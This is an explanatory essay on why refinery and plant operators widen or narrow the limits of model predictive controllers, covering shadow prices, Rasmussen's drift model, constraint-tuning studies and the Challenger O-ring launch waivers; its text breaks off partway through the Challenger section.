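# How operators widen an automated controller's limits under pressure for performance

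## What a controller's limits are and why there is pressure to widen them

An automated controller runs equipment by measuring it and adjusting valves, burners, pumps or fans, often every few seconds, without a person deciding each adjustment. Refineries, power stations, electricity grids and data centres depend on such controllers. Many controllers contain an optimizer, which calculates the most profitable or most efficient way to run the equipment at that moment. People restrict this calculation beforehand by setting a highest or lowest value, called a constraint limit, for each important variable.

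The most profitable operating point very often lies on one of these limits. Moving the limit would then earn the plant a definite sum per hour, which the people who run the plant can usually work out. They find it much harder to work out how much the move would raise the risk of an accident. Under those conditions, staff have raised alarm points, disabled shutdown functions and signed exceptions to written rules. Some of these changes did no harm, because the old limit was stricter than the equipment needed or the instrument behind it was faulty, but others preceded explosions and floods.

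In refineries and chemical plants, the usual optimizing controller is model predictive control (MPC). At each interval, the controller uses a model of the process to predict temperatures, pressures and flows, and computes the best sequence of adjustments within the limits. It makes only the first adjustment, then repeats the calculation with new measurements. In the typical plant described in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003), a plant-wide optimizer chooses targets about once a day, and a local optimizer for each unit refines them every hour. The predictive controller moves the unit towards those targets every minute, and simple loops on single valves act every second.

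### The layers of limits on one furnace

"Limit" can refer to several different numbers on the same piece of equipment, and different people are responsible for them. For example, a hypothetical refinery furnace, in which burners heat oil as it flows through steel tubes, might have the following limits.

| Layer | Value | Who normally sets it | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design limit | 600 °C | The designer and manufacturer, from the strength of the steel | Beyond it nobody vouches for the tubes |
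| Safe operating limit | 590 °C | Process and safety engineers, in the plant's documents | Staff must carry out a set response |
| Trip point | 585 °C | Instrument and safety engineers | An interlock cuts off the fuel automatically |
| Alarm | 575 °C | Engineers together with operations staff | An operator has a few minutes to act |
| Bound on the operator limit | 565 °C | Control engineers | The software accepts no higher entry |
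| Operator limit | 560 °C | Control-room operators | The optimizer goes no further |

Some plants merge two of these layers or order them slightly differently, but the gaps between them have a purpose. The trip point lies below the safe operating limit because a furnace stays hot for a while after the fuel stops. The alarm lies far enough below the trip point to give an operator roughly the time needed to notice, think and act. Each gap therefore depends on assumptions about how fast the temperature can climb, how accurate the thermometers are and how busy the control room is.

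Changing one limit affects how often the next one is reached. Suppose small upsets routinely push the temperature up by 7 °C. With the operator limit at 560 °C, such an upset peaks at 567 °C and the alarm does not sound. If the limit is raised to 570 °C, the same upset peaks at 577 °C and sets off the alarm. Soon the alarm sounds every day for upsets that have never hurt anyone, which gives staff a defensible reason to raise the alarm threshold too.

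Damage to the tubes also builds up below the limit in the top row of the table. Steel tubes under heat and pressure stretch slowly, and they stretch faster when hotter, so a furnace can wear out its tubes early without ever crossing a limit.

The optimizer receives only the bottom row, with no information about why the number is 560 or what lies above it. In *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024) studied a distillation column at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava and had to distinguish the limits in the controller's technical documentation from those that operators had temporarily typed in. Operators there usually tightened limits to steady the column during a disturbance, though they sometimes relaxed one. They were supposed to restore the documented value afterward, and when they forgot, the plant lost money. A plant engineer who asks an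 operator to widen a limit may therefore only be asking them to restore the documented value.

The same column's limits are also either hard, meaning the calculation may never cross them, or soft, meaning it may cross them at a penalty. Engineers often place a soft limit inside a hard one as a buffer.

### Why the best point lies on a limit

If every extra tonne of feed earns the same profit, however much the furnace is already processing, then adding feed keeps raising profit until a limit is reached. The same holds with many variables. A linear objective has a constant slope, so some direction always improves it, and improvement stops only at a corner where enough limits meet to block every such direction. A curved objective can peak inside the limits. A cooling fan is an example, since beyond a certain speed it uses more electricity than it saves elsewhere.

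Real process plants are close enough to the linear case that a unit's economic operating point often lies where constraints intersect, a fact Qin and Badgwell call well known. A limit that the optimum rests against is called an active constraint. In one hour that Vargan and colleagues examined closely, 8 of the column's 58 limits were active. The other 50 could have moved a little without changing the optimum.

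Now give the furnace some economics. Each tonne of feed earns $5. The furnace temperature in degrees Celsius is 500 + 0.5F, where F is the feed in tonnes an hour, because more feed needs more firing. The temperature limit is 560 °C, and a unit downstream can take no more than 140 tonnes an hour. The optimizer's problem is then:

- maximize 5F
- subject to 500 + 0.5F ≤ 560
- and F ≤ 140

The temperature limit caps F at 120 tonnes an hour and the downstream unit caps it at 140, so the optimum is 120 tonnes an hour, at a profit of $600 an hour.

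If somebody raises the limit by 1 °C, the furnace can take 2 more tonnes an hour, which earn $10. That $10 an hour per degree is the shadow price of the temperature limit: the gain in the optimizer's objective from widening an active limit by one unit. Mathematicians call it a Lagrange multiplier, and it costs nothing extra to calculate, because solving the optimization produces it as a by-product. (Whether anyone looks at it is a different matter. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers* (2021) complains that the tools for displaying what such a controller is doing have lagged well behind the algorithms.)

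Widening the limit by 5 °C earns $50 an hour, or $438,000 over a year of continuous running, and another 5 °C earns the same. At 570 °C the feed reaches 140 tonnes an hour, which fills the downstream unit, so the shadow price of the temperature limit drops to zero. The pressure to widen limits then moves to the downstream unit, where each extra tonne of capacity is worth $5 an hour.

A shadow price therefore holds only for the conditions under which it was calculated. If maintenance downstream cuts that unit's capacity to 110 tonnes an hour, the furnace runs at 555 °C, and raising the temperature limit brings no benefit until the work is over. In *Coordinator MPC for maximizing plant throughput*, Aske, Strand and Skogestad (2008) dealt with a plant whose bottleneck moved frequently, and argued that an optimizer that models only steady conditions cannot keep up with such changes.

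Steadier control can earn part of this money without changing the limit, and historically this was the main argument for buying an MPC controller. Under poor control the temperature might swing by 5 °C either way, so the operators hold the average at 555 °C to keep the peaks within the limit. A better controller cuts the swings to 1 °C, so the average can rise to 559 °C and the furnace takes 8 more tonnes an hour, worth about $350,000 a year. Qin and Badgwell trace this reasoning to the first published account of industrial MPC, from the 1970s. According to that account, steadier control earns little in itself, and the money comes from moving the target closer to the constraint, which was worth $150,000 a year on one refinery column.

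Once the average is within a degree of the limit, better control can add almost nothing more, and gaining another $438,000 requires a different limit.

### What the shadow price leaves out

The optimizer's objective includes feed and profit but has no term for a burst tube. Suppose a furnace failure would cost $100 million and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year at 560 °C. The expected loss is then $100,000 a year. Running hotter raises the chance of failure, and the expected loss depends on how fast it rises. The table compares two cases, one in which the yearly probability doubles with each 5 °C increase and one in which it triples.

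| Limit | Extra profit a year | Expected loss if each step doubles the risk | Expected loss if each step triples it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 °C | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 565 °C | $438,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| 570 °C | $876,000 | $400,000 | $900,000 |

Each 5 °C step adds $438,000 of profit before expected losses. If each step doubles the risk, going from 560 to 565 °C adds $100,000 of expected loss and going from 565 to 570 °C adds $200,000, so both steps are profitable. If each step triples the risk, the first adds $200,000 of expected loss and is still profitable, but the second adds $600,000 and is not. The second step breaks even when each step multiplies the risk by about 2.65.

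In the tripling case, a manager who considers the whole 10 °C as one proposal would approve it, because the extra profit of $876,000 exceeds the extra expected loss of $800,000 by $76,000. Stopping at 565 °C would have been worth $238,000. Small steps give the better answer here, despite their bad reputation in the study of accidents, provided that somebody recalculates the expected loss at every step.

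That proviso is the hard part. The software can calculate the $10 an hour precisely, but the factor by which 5 °C multiplies the risk of failure has to be estimated from metallurgy, inspection reports and judgement. An honest engineer might well say "somewhere between two and three", and the answer changes within that range.

The plant can learn little about whether the risk doubles or triples with each step by running at 570 °C and watching for failures. The yearly probability of failure at that temperature is 0.4% if the risk doubles and 0.9% if it triples, so the chance of ten years without a failure is about 96% in the first case and about 91% in the second. Someone who started out thinking the two cases equally likely should, after ten years without a failure, favour doubling by only 51 to 49. Reaching odds of ten to one would take more than 450 years without a failure. This calculation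 treats the years as independent, which favours this method, because tubes that stretch slowly carry the damage of one year into the next.

The people involved have shorter time horizons than that. A manager who raises the limit to 570 °C and leaves after three years has about a 97% chance of leaving with higher output and no accident, even in the tripling case. The calculation also assumes that whoever collects the $438,000 pays the $100 million, and that a failure causes only financial losses. Workers and neighbours bear some of the risk but get none of the profit, and the limit should be lower if their losses are counted.

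The 560 °C limit may still be lower than it needs to be. If the designer had already added a few degrees for safety and the engineers who chose the limit added a few more, the real probability at 570 °C might be lower than any in the table. In that case, the plant is needlessly losing $876,000 a year. Because arguments for widening a limit can be correct, a business would not keep a blanket rule against them for long.

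### Rasmussen's model of migration

The furnace has one limit and one price, but the standard account of how such pressure acts on a whole organisation has three boundaries. It comes from *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), by Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial risk for decades at the Risø National Laboratory. The paper describes the possible ways of working as a space within these boundaries. Beyond the boundary of economic failure, the organisation cannot cover its costs. Beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload, people cannot keep up. Beyond the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, the work goes out of control, and there may be an accident if the crossing is irreversible.

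People have plenty of freedom inside this space, and they try shortcuts and variations as local conditions change. Rasmussen compares these small experiments to the "Brownian movements" of molecules in a gas. They would have no overall direction by themselves, but two gradients act on them. Management supplies a cost gradient, which pushes people away from economic failure, and workers find an effort gradient, which leads them away from overload. Both gradients lead towards the boundary of acceptable performance, so behaviour is likely to migrate systematically towards it without anyone intending this.

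The furnace fits this quite well. The $10 an hour is the cost gradient. Once the furnace runs hotter, the alarm sounds every day and creates extra work, so a tired operator who wants its threshold raised is following the effort gradient and may not care about the profit.

Rasmussen argues that nobody notices the migration because well-designed plants have several defences, one behind another, and losing one has no visible effect as long as the others hold. How far each person can safely go then depends on what other people have done to the remaining defences. His example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in separate departments had decided on equipment loads, passenger numbers, schedules and docking procedure, each to save money or time, and none of them could see how these decisions combined. He says much the same of Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl.

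He is sceptical of the usual remedies. If engineers widen the margin, people tend to use it up, as some drivers did when their cars got anti-lock brakes. Safety campaigns counter the pressure towards the boundary, but only while somebody keeps them going. He puts more hope in finding out where the boundary is, showing it to the people who work near it and letting them practise there. He adds that operating close to a known boundary may be safer than keeping a large margin that shrinks unpredictably, which is an argument for widening some limits.

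The model leaves out nearly everything an engineer would need to apply it. Rasmussen's diagram has no axes, no unit for movement, no way to measure how far a plant is from the boundary and no speed of migration. He thinks risk analysis can state the conditions of safe operation for tightly designed systems such as power and process plants, but he calls this a research issue for looser kinds of work. Cook and Rasmussen (2005) write in *Going solid*, a paper about overfull hospitals, that the location of the boundary is uncertain in practice and that only accidents give unambiguous information about it.

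This makes the model easy to apply after an accident but hard to test beforehand. The evidence for migration comes mainly from disasters, and any disaster under commercial pressure can be described as a drift towards the boundary. Court reports don't cover plants that were under the same pressure but did not drift. The model is best used as a list of things to look for (who felt which pressure, and which defences had already gone). Showing that cost moved people towards the boundary in a particular case still requires evidence from that case.

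The 1997 diagram shows behaviour moving, but a plant's written limits can move too, and the difference matters a great deal for controllers. Cook and Rasmussen allow for this with a marginal boundary, the line that an organisation treats as the edge of acceptable operation, some way inside the true one. Publicised accidents push this line inwards in steps. In quiet times, people cross it on purpose to see whether it is real, and when nothing happens, it gradually moves outwards. Cook and Rasmussen call this "flirting with the margin". The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which a group comes to accept as normal what it once treated as a departure from the standard.

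Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, tries to measure both how a limit moves and how the system's state moves. The margin is the limit minus the current state, so a change in the margin equals the change in the limit minus the change in the state. His test system was software that repeats failed requests, with a limit on the share of attempts that may be repeats. When he cut the limit from 50% to 20% and left the software's behaviour unchanged, the calculated distance to the nearest limit fell from 1.394 to 0.193 on his scale. The limits in this test were administrative, and he had not yet connected them to real failures of the service. He did not measure pressures inside the organisation.

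The margin is the limit minus the temperature, so a margin of zero doesn't show whether the limit has been raised. When the furnace runs at 560 °C with a limit of 560 °C, the margin on the operator's screen is zero. If somebody raises the limit to 570 °C, the margin jumps to 10 °C, but within hours the optimizer raises the feed and the margin returns to zero. The screen again shows a furnace running at its limit and in full compliance with it. Only a record of the limit itself, with dates and names, would show that the furnace is 10 °C hotter.

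### Four ways a limit loosens

There are four ways to loosen a limit. The simplest is to raise the number, but a limit can also become less restrictive while the number stays the same.

1. A changed number. Somebody enters 570 in place of 560. On the invented furnace an operator could go as far as 565 °C alone, and beyond that an engineer would have to raise the bound first, in a well-run plant after a formal review known as management of change.
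2. A bypass. The trip point stays at 585 °C in every document, but a technician has disabled the interlock and the fuel would keep flowing.
3. An approved exception, which plants call a waiver or a variance. A manager signs a paper that permits temperatures of up to 580 °C, above the alarm but below the trip point, for two weeks, in principle for a stated reason and with an end date.
4. A tolerated exceedance. The limit stands and the interlock works, but the temperature goes over the alarm point every afternoon and nobody does what the procedure requires.

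The ways of widening a limit leave very different records. A changed number may appear only as a line in a software log, while a variance is signed. A tolerated exceedance may be recorded only in the temperature data, which would alarm only a reader who remembers what the limit was for.

Operators may also bypass the same limit for different reasons. One technician may bypass a furnace's interlock because a faulty thermometer reads 30 °C too high and keeps causing nuisance trips, which are shutdowns with no hazard present. Another may do it on the last day of the quarter to meet a production target. The furnace is equally unprotected in both cases. A nuisance trip also costs $600 for every hour the furnace stands idle, so the technician with the faulty thermometer has an economic reason as well to use the bypass today and put off replacing the thermometer.

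## Refinery controllers: calculating the value of a wider limit, and what operators do

The invented furnace had only one limit worth moving, but a real refinery controller has dozens, and widening one can change the value of widening the others. In the 2000s, researchers at the University of Alberta and an engineer at Syncrude, a company that produces crude oil from the Alberta oil sands, developed a calculation for choosing which limits to relax and estimating the profit from doing so, which they called constraint tuning. The operators of the Slovnaft column in Bratislava mostly narrowed limits instead.

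### Working back from a target profit

Xu, Huang and Tamayo presented an early version of the method at a 2006 conference, in *Assessment of Economic Performance of Model Predictive Control through Variance/Constraint Tuning*. They first calculate what a plant would earn if nothing fluctuated and each average could sit exactly on its most profitable limit. In practice, as on the furnace, fluctuations keep the average back from the limit. The method sets this distance at two standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the typical size of the fluctuations), which keeps a variable within its limits about 95% of the time. Xu and colleagues think a controller is too conservative if it never lets a variable cross a limit.

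Engineers can then bring the achievable profit closer to the ideal by reducing the fluctuations or widening the limits. To widen the limits, the user sets a target, such as 80% of the ideal gain, and the software searches for wider limits that reach it while keeping the largest single change as small as possible.

The test case was a hydrotreater, a unit that uses hydrogen to remove sulphur and nitrogen from gas oil. Its controller handled 41 outputs (measured results such as temperatures and product qualities) and 15 inputs (the valves and set-points it can move), and the study used 26.5 hours of data. The ideal gain over current operation was 196.7 units. Shifting the averages within the existing limits would achieve only 13.1 units, or 6.7% of that gain, so the unit was already running about as close to its limits as the fluctuations allowed. To reach 80% of the ideal gain, staff would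 have to widen the limits on 11 outputs and 4 inputs. By the same calculation, steadier control of 9 outputs and 5 inputs would reach that target without changing any limits.

In a master's thesis at Alberta, *Probabilistic Approach for MPC Performance Assessment*, Agarwal (2007) tried this method on two distillation columns and found some of its recommendations impractical. Some involved widening a limit by 100% or more, and some involved product-quality limits that nobody wanted to change.

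### Solving 128 versions of one column

*Bayesian Approach for Constraint Analysis of MPC and Industrial Application* (Agarwal, Huang and Tamayo, 2007) begins with a list of the limits that may be moved, to keep its advice usable. The method then has five steps.

1. Engineers mark the limits of each variable as adjustable or not. Both of the paper's case studies have seven adjustable variables.
2. The software widens an adjustable range by 10%, half of it at each end. A temperature range of 500 to 560 °C, for example, becomes 497 to 563 °C.
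3. Each of the seven ranges either widens or stays as it is, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations. For every combination, the software finds the most profitable average operating point, again two standard deviations inside the limits. It relies on a table of gains, which state how far each output eventually moves when an input moves by one unit.
4. The software adds the fluctuations back. It assumes that each product-quality variable follows a bell curve around its new average, as wide as the one in the plant's data. It divides the variable's range into six zones (one below the low limit, four equal ones inside the limits and one above the high limit) and calculates the probability of each.
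5. It multiplies the probability of each zone by what the product is worth there and adds up the results. The sum is the expected return.

Suppose a product spends 70% of its time in a zone worth 100 units, 28% in a zone worth 80, and 2% off specification, where it is worth nothing. The expected return is 70 + 22.4 + 0 = 92.4 units. If a wider limit elsewhere in the column changes those shares to 90%, 9% and 1%, the expected return rises to 97.2 units, so the wider limit is worth 4.8 units.

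The number of optimizations doubles with each extra adjustable variable. Seven variables require 128, but twenty would require more than a million, so the method suits a short list of variables.

A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of linked probabilities, then connects the seven yes-or-no decisions to the quality zones. Engineers can enter a decision, such as widening one range, to get the expected return, or enter a target return to get the decisions that most probably go with it. They can also set a preference for each limit beforehand. A value of 0.8 means the limit has an 80% tendency to change, so an engineer reluctant to move a limit could enter a low value. Both case studies use 0.5 throughout, which expresses no preference.

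### What the wider reflux limit earned

Both case studies concern distillation columns, which separate a hot liquid mixture by boiling point. Vapour leaves the top of the column and condenses, and part of the condensed liquid returns to the column as reflux. More reflux generally gives a cleaner separation. One case study used a column in an industrial plant, and the other simulated a column that splits petrol into a light and a heavy fraction. The paper gives the returns without specifying their units.

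| | Industrial column | Simulated column |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs and inputs | 8 and 5 | 10 and 4 |
| Outputs that affect the return | 1 | 2 |
| Return from present operation | 123.20 | 145.36 |
| Return after widening the reflux limit | 123.80 | 173.27 |
| Increase | 0.5% | 19% |
| Target return entered | 123.90 | 165.00 |
| Limits to change for that target | Column pressure, reflux, and the temperature of a returning coolant stream | Feed-temperature valve |

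(The paper's text gives the simulated reflux the label that its own table assigns to column pressure. Agarwal reports the same figures in the thesis and makes clear that the change was to reflux.)

Agarwal and colleagues call the 0.5% increase for the industrial column marginal. Most of the 19% increase for the simulated column probably didn't come from the wider limit. The starting figure of 145.36 is for the column as it was running, while the figure of 173.27 is for the column with a wider limit and running at its best operating point. A fair test would compare the best operation under the old limits with the best operation under the new ones.

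The thesis makes that comparison in a later chapter, with a different optimizer and the same starting figure. The best operation within the existing limits yields 190.64 units, an improvement of 45.28. Wider limits raise the result to 192.38, adding 1.74 units, or about 4% of the total improvement of 47.02, even though this version allowed one limit to move by 50%. The column had a lot of room inside its old limits. The boiling point of its light petrol averaged 68, between limits of 40 and 70, although the objective was to make it as low as possible.

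The figure also includes the effect of widening other limits. When the network calculates the return from widening the reflux range, it leaves the other six decisions at 0.5 each, so the result is an average over 64 combinations. In 63 of them, at least one other range is wider too. The same is true of the 123.80 for the industrial column. Neither number gives the value of widening the reflux limit alone, but an engineer could calculate it from the 128 solutions.

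All these returns come from offline calculations. Agarwal and colleagues do not report that anyone widened the reflux limit on the plant and measured the result.

### What the expected return leaves out

Only two of the simulated column's ten outputs affect the return. Light petrol earns 65 units at its best and nothing if its boiling point exceeds the high limit. The furnace that heats the bottom of the column earns 200 units when its load is lowest and nothing when the load exceeds its limit. The other eight outputs, including column pressure, earn nothing whether they are below, within or above their limits. The pressure could therefore stay above its limit all year without changing the expected return, as long as the petrol and the furnace load did not change.

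The pressure limit restricts the search for the best operating point, but with the same 5% tolerance as every other limit. That tolerance is sensible for a product that the refinery can blend or reprocess, but much less so for a safety limit. Agarwal writes in the thesis introduction that some variables "must never violate" their limits for safety or environmental reasons.

According to the thesis, the column's maximum reflux limit prevents flooding, in which liquid builds up on the trays until the separation fails. The maximum pressure keeps the column well below the setting of its safety valve, and the minimum pressure prevents another kind of flooding, in which fast vapour carries liquid upwards. The list of adjustable limits for the simulated column includes reflux and pressure but no separate variable for flooding. A second limit, on the measured reflux flow, stayed fixed at about 650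 units, far above the range of 433 to 565 in which the reflux had been running.

The industrial column was better protected because its controller treated flooding as an output with its own limit, which the list marks as not adjustable. In the calculation, extra reflux could therefore raise profit only until the column came close to flooding. This may be why the wider reflux limit added so little profit there, though Agarwal and colleagues do not discuss it. They also do not explain who marked the flooding limit as fixed, or why. That choice matters a lot because the method accounts for damage almost entirely through the list of which limits may move.

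A penalty for damage would be easy to add to the formula, but its size would be as hard to estimate as it is for the furnace tubes, because a few hours or days of normal operating data contain almost no information about it.

Constraint tuning is still useful for deciding which limits deserve an engineer's attention. According to Agarwal, it is not uncommon for companies to set limits conservatively without knowing what this costs, which was one motive for the work. An engineer can reasonably decide not to spend a month on a safety review if widening a limit would earn only 0.5%, but the review is worth doing if the gain would be 19%. A person still has to carry out the review and enter the new limit, whereas the algorithms described later relax their own constraints.

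### Documented limits and the limits in force

Constraint tuning starts from the current limits, whoever set them. In their study of the Slovnaft column, Vargan and colleagues call the documented limits "ideal" constraints and the limits in force "real" constraints. They state that the real constraints are usually tighter but give no count to support this.

They built a copy of the controller's optimizer, simplified to steady conditions, and applied it to 48 hourly snapshots of the column. Solving the optimization problem with the real limits gave a shadow price for each active limit. They then replaced one real limit with its documented value, solved the problem again and took the difference as the loss from that limit. Both methods ranked the limits in the same order at every hour, so the shadow prices were good enough for changes this small.

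The paper describes one hour in detail. Eight limits were active in that hour, but the analysis excludes one because the column was already exceeding it. Four of the remaining seven were at their documented values, and three were tighter. The paper identifies these three only by number.

| High limit on | Value in force | Documented value | Loss per unit of tightening | Loss in that hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
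| Variable 20 | 368 | 369 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Variable 8 | 316 | 326 | 9,999 | 99,990 |
| Variable 1 | 191.5 | 195 | 93.2 | 326 |

The last column is the loss per unit multiplied by the size of the change. It shows that the tight limit on variable 8 cost ten times as much as the one on variable 20, even though the two tie for first place in a ranking by loss per unit. The changes themselves were only about 0.3%, 3% and 2% of the documented values. (The text of the paper gives 1.83% as the largest, which does not fit the 10-unit change on variable 8.)

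Vargan and colleagues plot these losses over the 48 hours in units of the controller's objective and give no amount of money. Converting them would be unwise, because the value 9,999 appears twice and the shadow price for variable 1 is exactly 100, which suggests that these are penalty weights an engineer entered in the software rather than market prices. The study therefore shows that narrowed limits made the calculated optimum worse, but not how much money Slovnaft lost.

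The operator returned the limit on variable 20 to its documented value after 12 hours. Vargan and colleagues recommend a closer look at the other two. They designed the tool to find limits that are too tight. Their plot would be a poor way to find limits that are too wide, because a limit wider than its documented value would produce a negative loss, which their logarithmic scale cannot show.

The four limits that stood at their documented values reveal more about who may widen a limit. One of them had a shadow price of 24 million per unit, against 9,999 for the tightened limits, though the variables have different units, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The recommendation for that limit was still "Keep the constraint in place." The Slovnaft tool does not recommend widening a limit past its documented value, however large the apparent gain. In constraint tuning, a 10% widening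 might undo an operator's temporary change or exceed the value that the designers documented, and the expected return would look the same in both cases.

### Why narrowed limits stay narrow

Operators often have good reasons to narrow a limit, which engineers call clamping. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers*, which draws on experience at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia, mentions faulty instruments and local operating conditions as reasons. Conditions can take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then staff may have forgotten the clamp.

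On the invented furnace, an operator who distrusts an erratic thermometer might lower the temperature limit from 560 to 550 °C until a technician can replace it. The feed drops from 120 to 100 tonnes an hour, which costs $100 an hour. If nobody restores the limit for two weeks after the replacement, the plant loses another $33,600. No alarm sounds, because the furnace is running well inside every limit that protects it.

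Somebody would probably notice this on a furnace with one important limit. But the catalytic cracker at Burnaby, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol, has a controller with 44 inputs and 64 outputs. Each input and output has a measured value, a target, an upper limit and a lower limit, so a full set of charts would contain more than 400 lines.

The effect of a clamp can also appear far from the clamp. Each clamped variable can take away some of the controller's freedom to move, and the optimizer has to make up for it elsewhere, for instance by cutting the feed. In some cases, the best move is to close a valve that the controller would normally open.

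Operators may find such moves baffling. In their 2015 review *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues describe a paper machine with two moisture targets. When one of its two steam supplies reached its limit, the controller let the first moisture reading drift below target to bring the second closer to its own. This was the correct compromise, but it looked like an overreaction to an operator used to separate control loops. Forbes and colleagues warn that operators who do not understand a controller may switch it off each time it puzzles them, and may leave it off for the rest of the shift. A forgotten clamp can therefore lead to the plant losing the whole benefit of the controller.

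Narrow limits also make an operator's job easier. Running a unit by hand against five or ten limits at once is very difficult, so operators normally keep a larger margin. In Rasmussen's model, the wish to save effort pushes people towards the boundary of safe operation, but on these columns it seems to push them away from it, because a steady unit with wide margins is less work to run. Operators also have to deal with any upset during their shift, while the lost profit appears, if at all, in someone else's monthly figures.

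Engineers look at these controllers much less often than operators do. Forbes and colleagues suggest that operations staff monitor them daily to weekly, engineers monthly to quarterly, and managers quarterly or less often. They add that responsibility for monitoring is often vague. An engineer who checks monthly or quarterly might first see a forgotten clamp several weeks after the reason for it has gone.

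### Using the optimizer's solution to reopen a limit

An engineer who wants a limit reopened has to show the operators which one is constraining the unit. The ordinary table of gains doesn't show this, because it gives the effect of each input when no limit is active. On the furnace, the gain is 0.5 °C for each extra tonne of feed. Once the temperature is at its limit, the engineer needs the inverse, which is two more tonnes of feed for each degree the limit is raised. When many limits are active, an operation called partial pivoting performs this inversion for all of them together. The resulting table shows how far each free input and each remaining output will move if a particular limit moves by one unit.

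A 2011 patent by Peterson and colleagues describes a method, called "constraint set relief", that uses this kind of analysis to tell operators which limits to adjust. Guerlain and colleagues described the problem of forgotten clamps in 2002 and designed a display to make the controller easier to understand, but plants did not adopt it as widely as expected.

*Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers* proposes a map with one row for each variable and one column for each moment. Colours show whether the variable was at its upper limit, at its lower limit or free. The refinery normally wants the target for the Burnaby cracker's feed rate at its upper limit, but in one example, which covers about 32 hours, the target fell below that limit.

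To find the cause, the engineer first removes every variable whose status did not change during the period. Software groups the remaining rows so that variables with similar patterns are next to each other, and the engineer looks for those that reached or left a limit when the feed fell. The engineer then uses the gains to identify which of these are directly linked to the feed. Because two variables can change status together without one causing the other, the engineer must use charts of the few that remain and knowledge of the process to determine which one was responsible.

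If a clamp is the cause, the engineer can tell the operators which limit to reopen and roughly how much feed they would regain. The same display shows the measured value, the target and the two limits in force but not the documented limit, so it could equally support a request to go beyond that limit. The Slovnaft list includes the documented limit. An operator who sees "316 in force, 326 documented" can tell that a request for 326 restores a limit and that a request for 330 needs someone else's approval.

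### How often operators change limits

The Alberta and Bratislava studies contain little evidence on how often operators widen, narrow or restore limits. Agarwal writes that changing some limits in daily operation is "not uncommon". Vargan and colleagues observed one restoration on one column in two days, which is too little to estimate a rate. Commercial secrecy makes such evidence harder to obtain. For example, Agarwal's thesis omits its industrial case studies for proprietary reasons.

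A refinery that archives its controller's data could compare the upper and lower limits at each run of the optimizer with the documented values. The comparison would show how often each limit was tighter or wider, by how much and for how long, but not why. An entry that changes a limit from 326 to 330 looks the same whether an engineer had just finished a safety review or the refinery was behind on its monthly production.

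## The Challenger launch constraint and normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. People made every decision about the limits involved, one flight at a time, and no automated optimizer played any part in the loss. The case still matters for controllers because Diane Vaughan built the concept of normalization of deviance on it. There is also a public record of the formal exceptions, with dates, names and the reasons people gave, which the refinery studies lack.

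### A seal that was not supposed to burn

Two solid-fuel booster rockets helped launch the shuttle. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, made each rocket's casing in steel segments, and crews at the launch site joined them by fitting the rim of one segment into a groove on the next. Two rubber O-rings sealed each of these "field joints", and putty kept the burning gas away from the rubber. If the primary O-ring failed, the secondary one was supposed to seal the gap. Another pair of O-rings sealed the joint between the casing and the nozzle.

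According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. A pressure test in 1977 revealed a more basic fault in the design. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the field joint, but the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches (1.3 mm), and later tests showed that the secondary O-ring could lose contact with the metal. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, objected in writing in 1978 and 1979.

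In December 1982, Marshall formally reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup. The joint now broke a programme rule that such systems must survive one failure, so NASA headquarters waived the rule in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. According to the Commission's account of interviews with two NASA officials, who were interviewed together, the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead. The man who signed it denied that the waiver and the flight were connected. Several managers continued to assume that the secondary O-ring would work in all but the worst cases.

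Meanwhile, the amount of damage that NASA accepted grew.

| Flight | What inspectors found afterwards | How NASA responded |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion on a primary O-ring in a field joint | The review for the next flight did not consider it |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Accepted erosion, with a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
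| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot beyond primary O-rings, and heat effects on a secondary one | Accepted the risk |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 0.171 inches of erosion on a nozzle primary that never sealed, and 0.032 on the secondary | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it |

Inspectors found heat damage or traces of hot gas at these seals on 2 of the first 9 flights and on 12 of the next 15. Some of this was caused by a safety check in which technicians pumped air between the O-rings of an assembled joint to test for leaks. They raised the pressure over the years because putty could hide a bad seal at low pressure. But the air also blew holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas could then reach the O-rings through those holes. As the test pressure on the nozzle joint rose from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to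 88%. Both organisations knew about this side effect and accepted it.

### One manager imposed the constraint and waived it

The damage from flight 51-B alarmed Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall. In July 1985, he and Marshall's problem assessment committee placed a launch constraint on the shuttle. Under a definition Marshall had circulated in 1980, such a constraint stood until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the upcoming flight.

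Mulloy told the Commission that a launch constraint meant managers had to discuss the problem at each flight readiness review and show that the latest damage was within their experience and that the earlier analysis still held. This was weaker than the written definition, which required that the problem be unlikely to happen again. Under Mulloy's version, the damage only had to resemble earlier damage, so each successful flight that returned with an eroded seal could make the next flight easier to approve.

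Mulloy had the authority to waive the constraint himself, and he did so for six flights in a row, from 51-F in July 1985 to 61-C in January 1986. Five of the six came back with heat damage or traces of hot gas at the O-rings.

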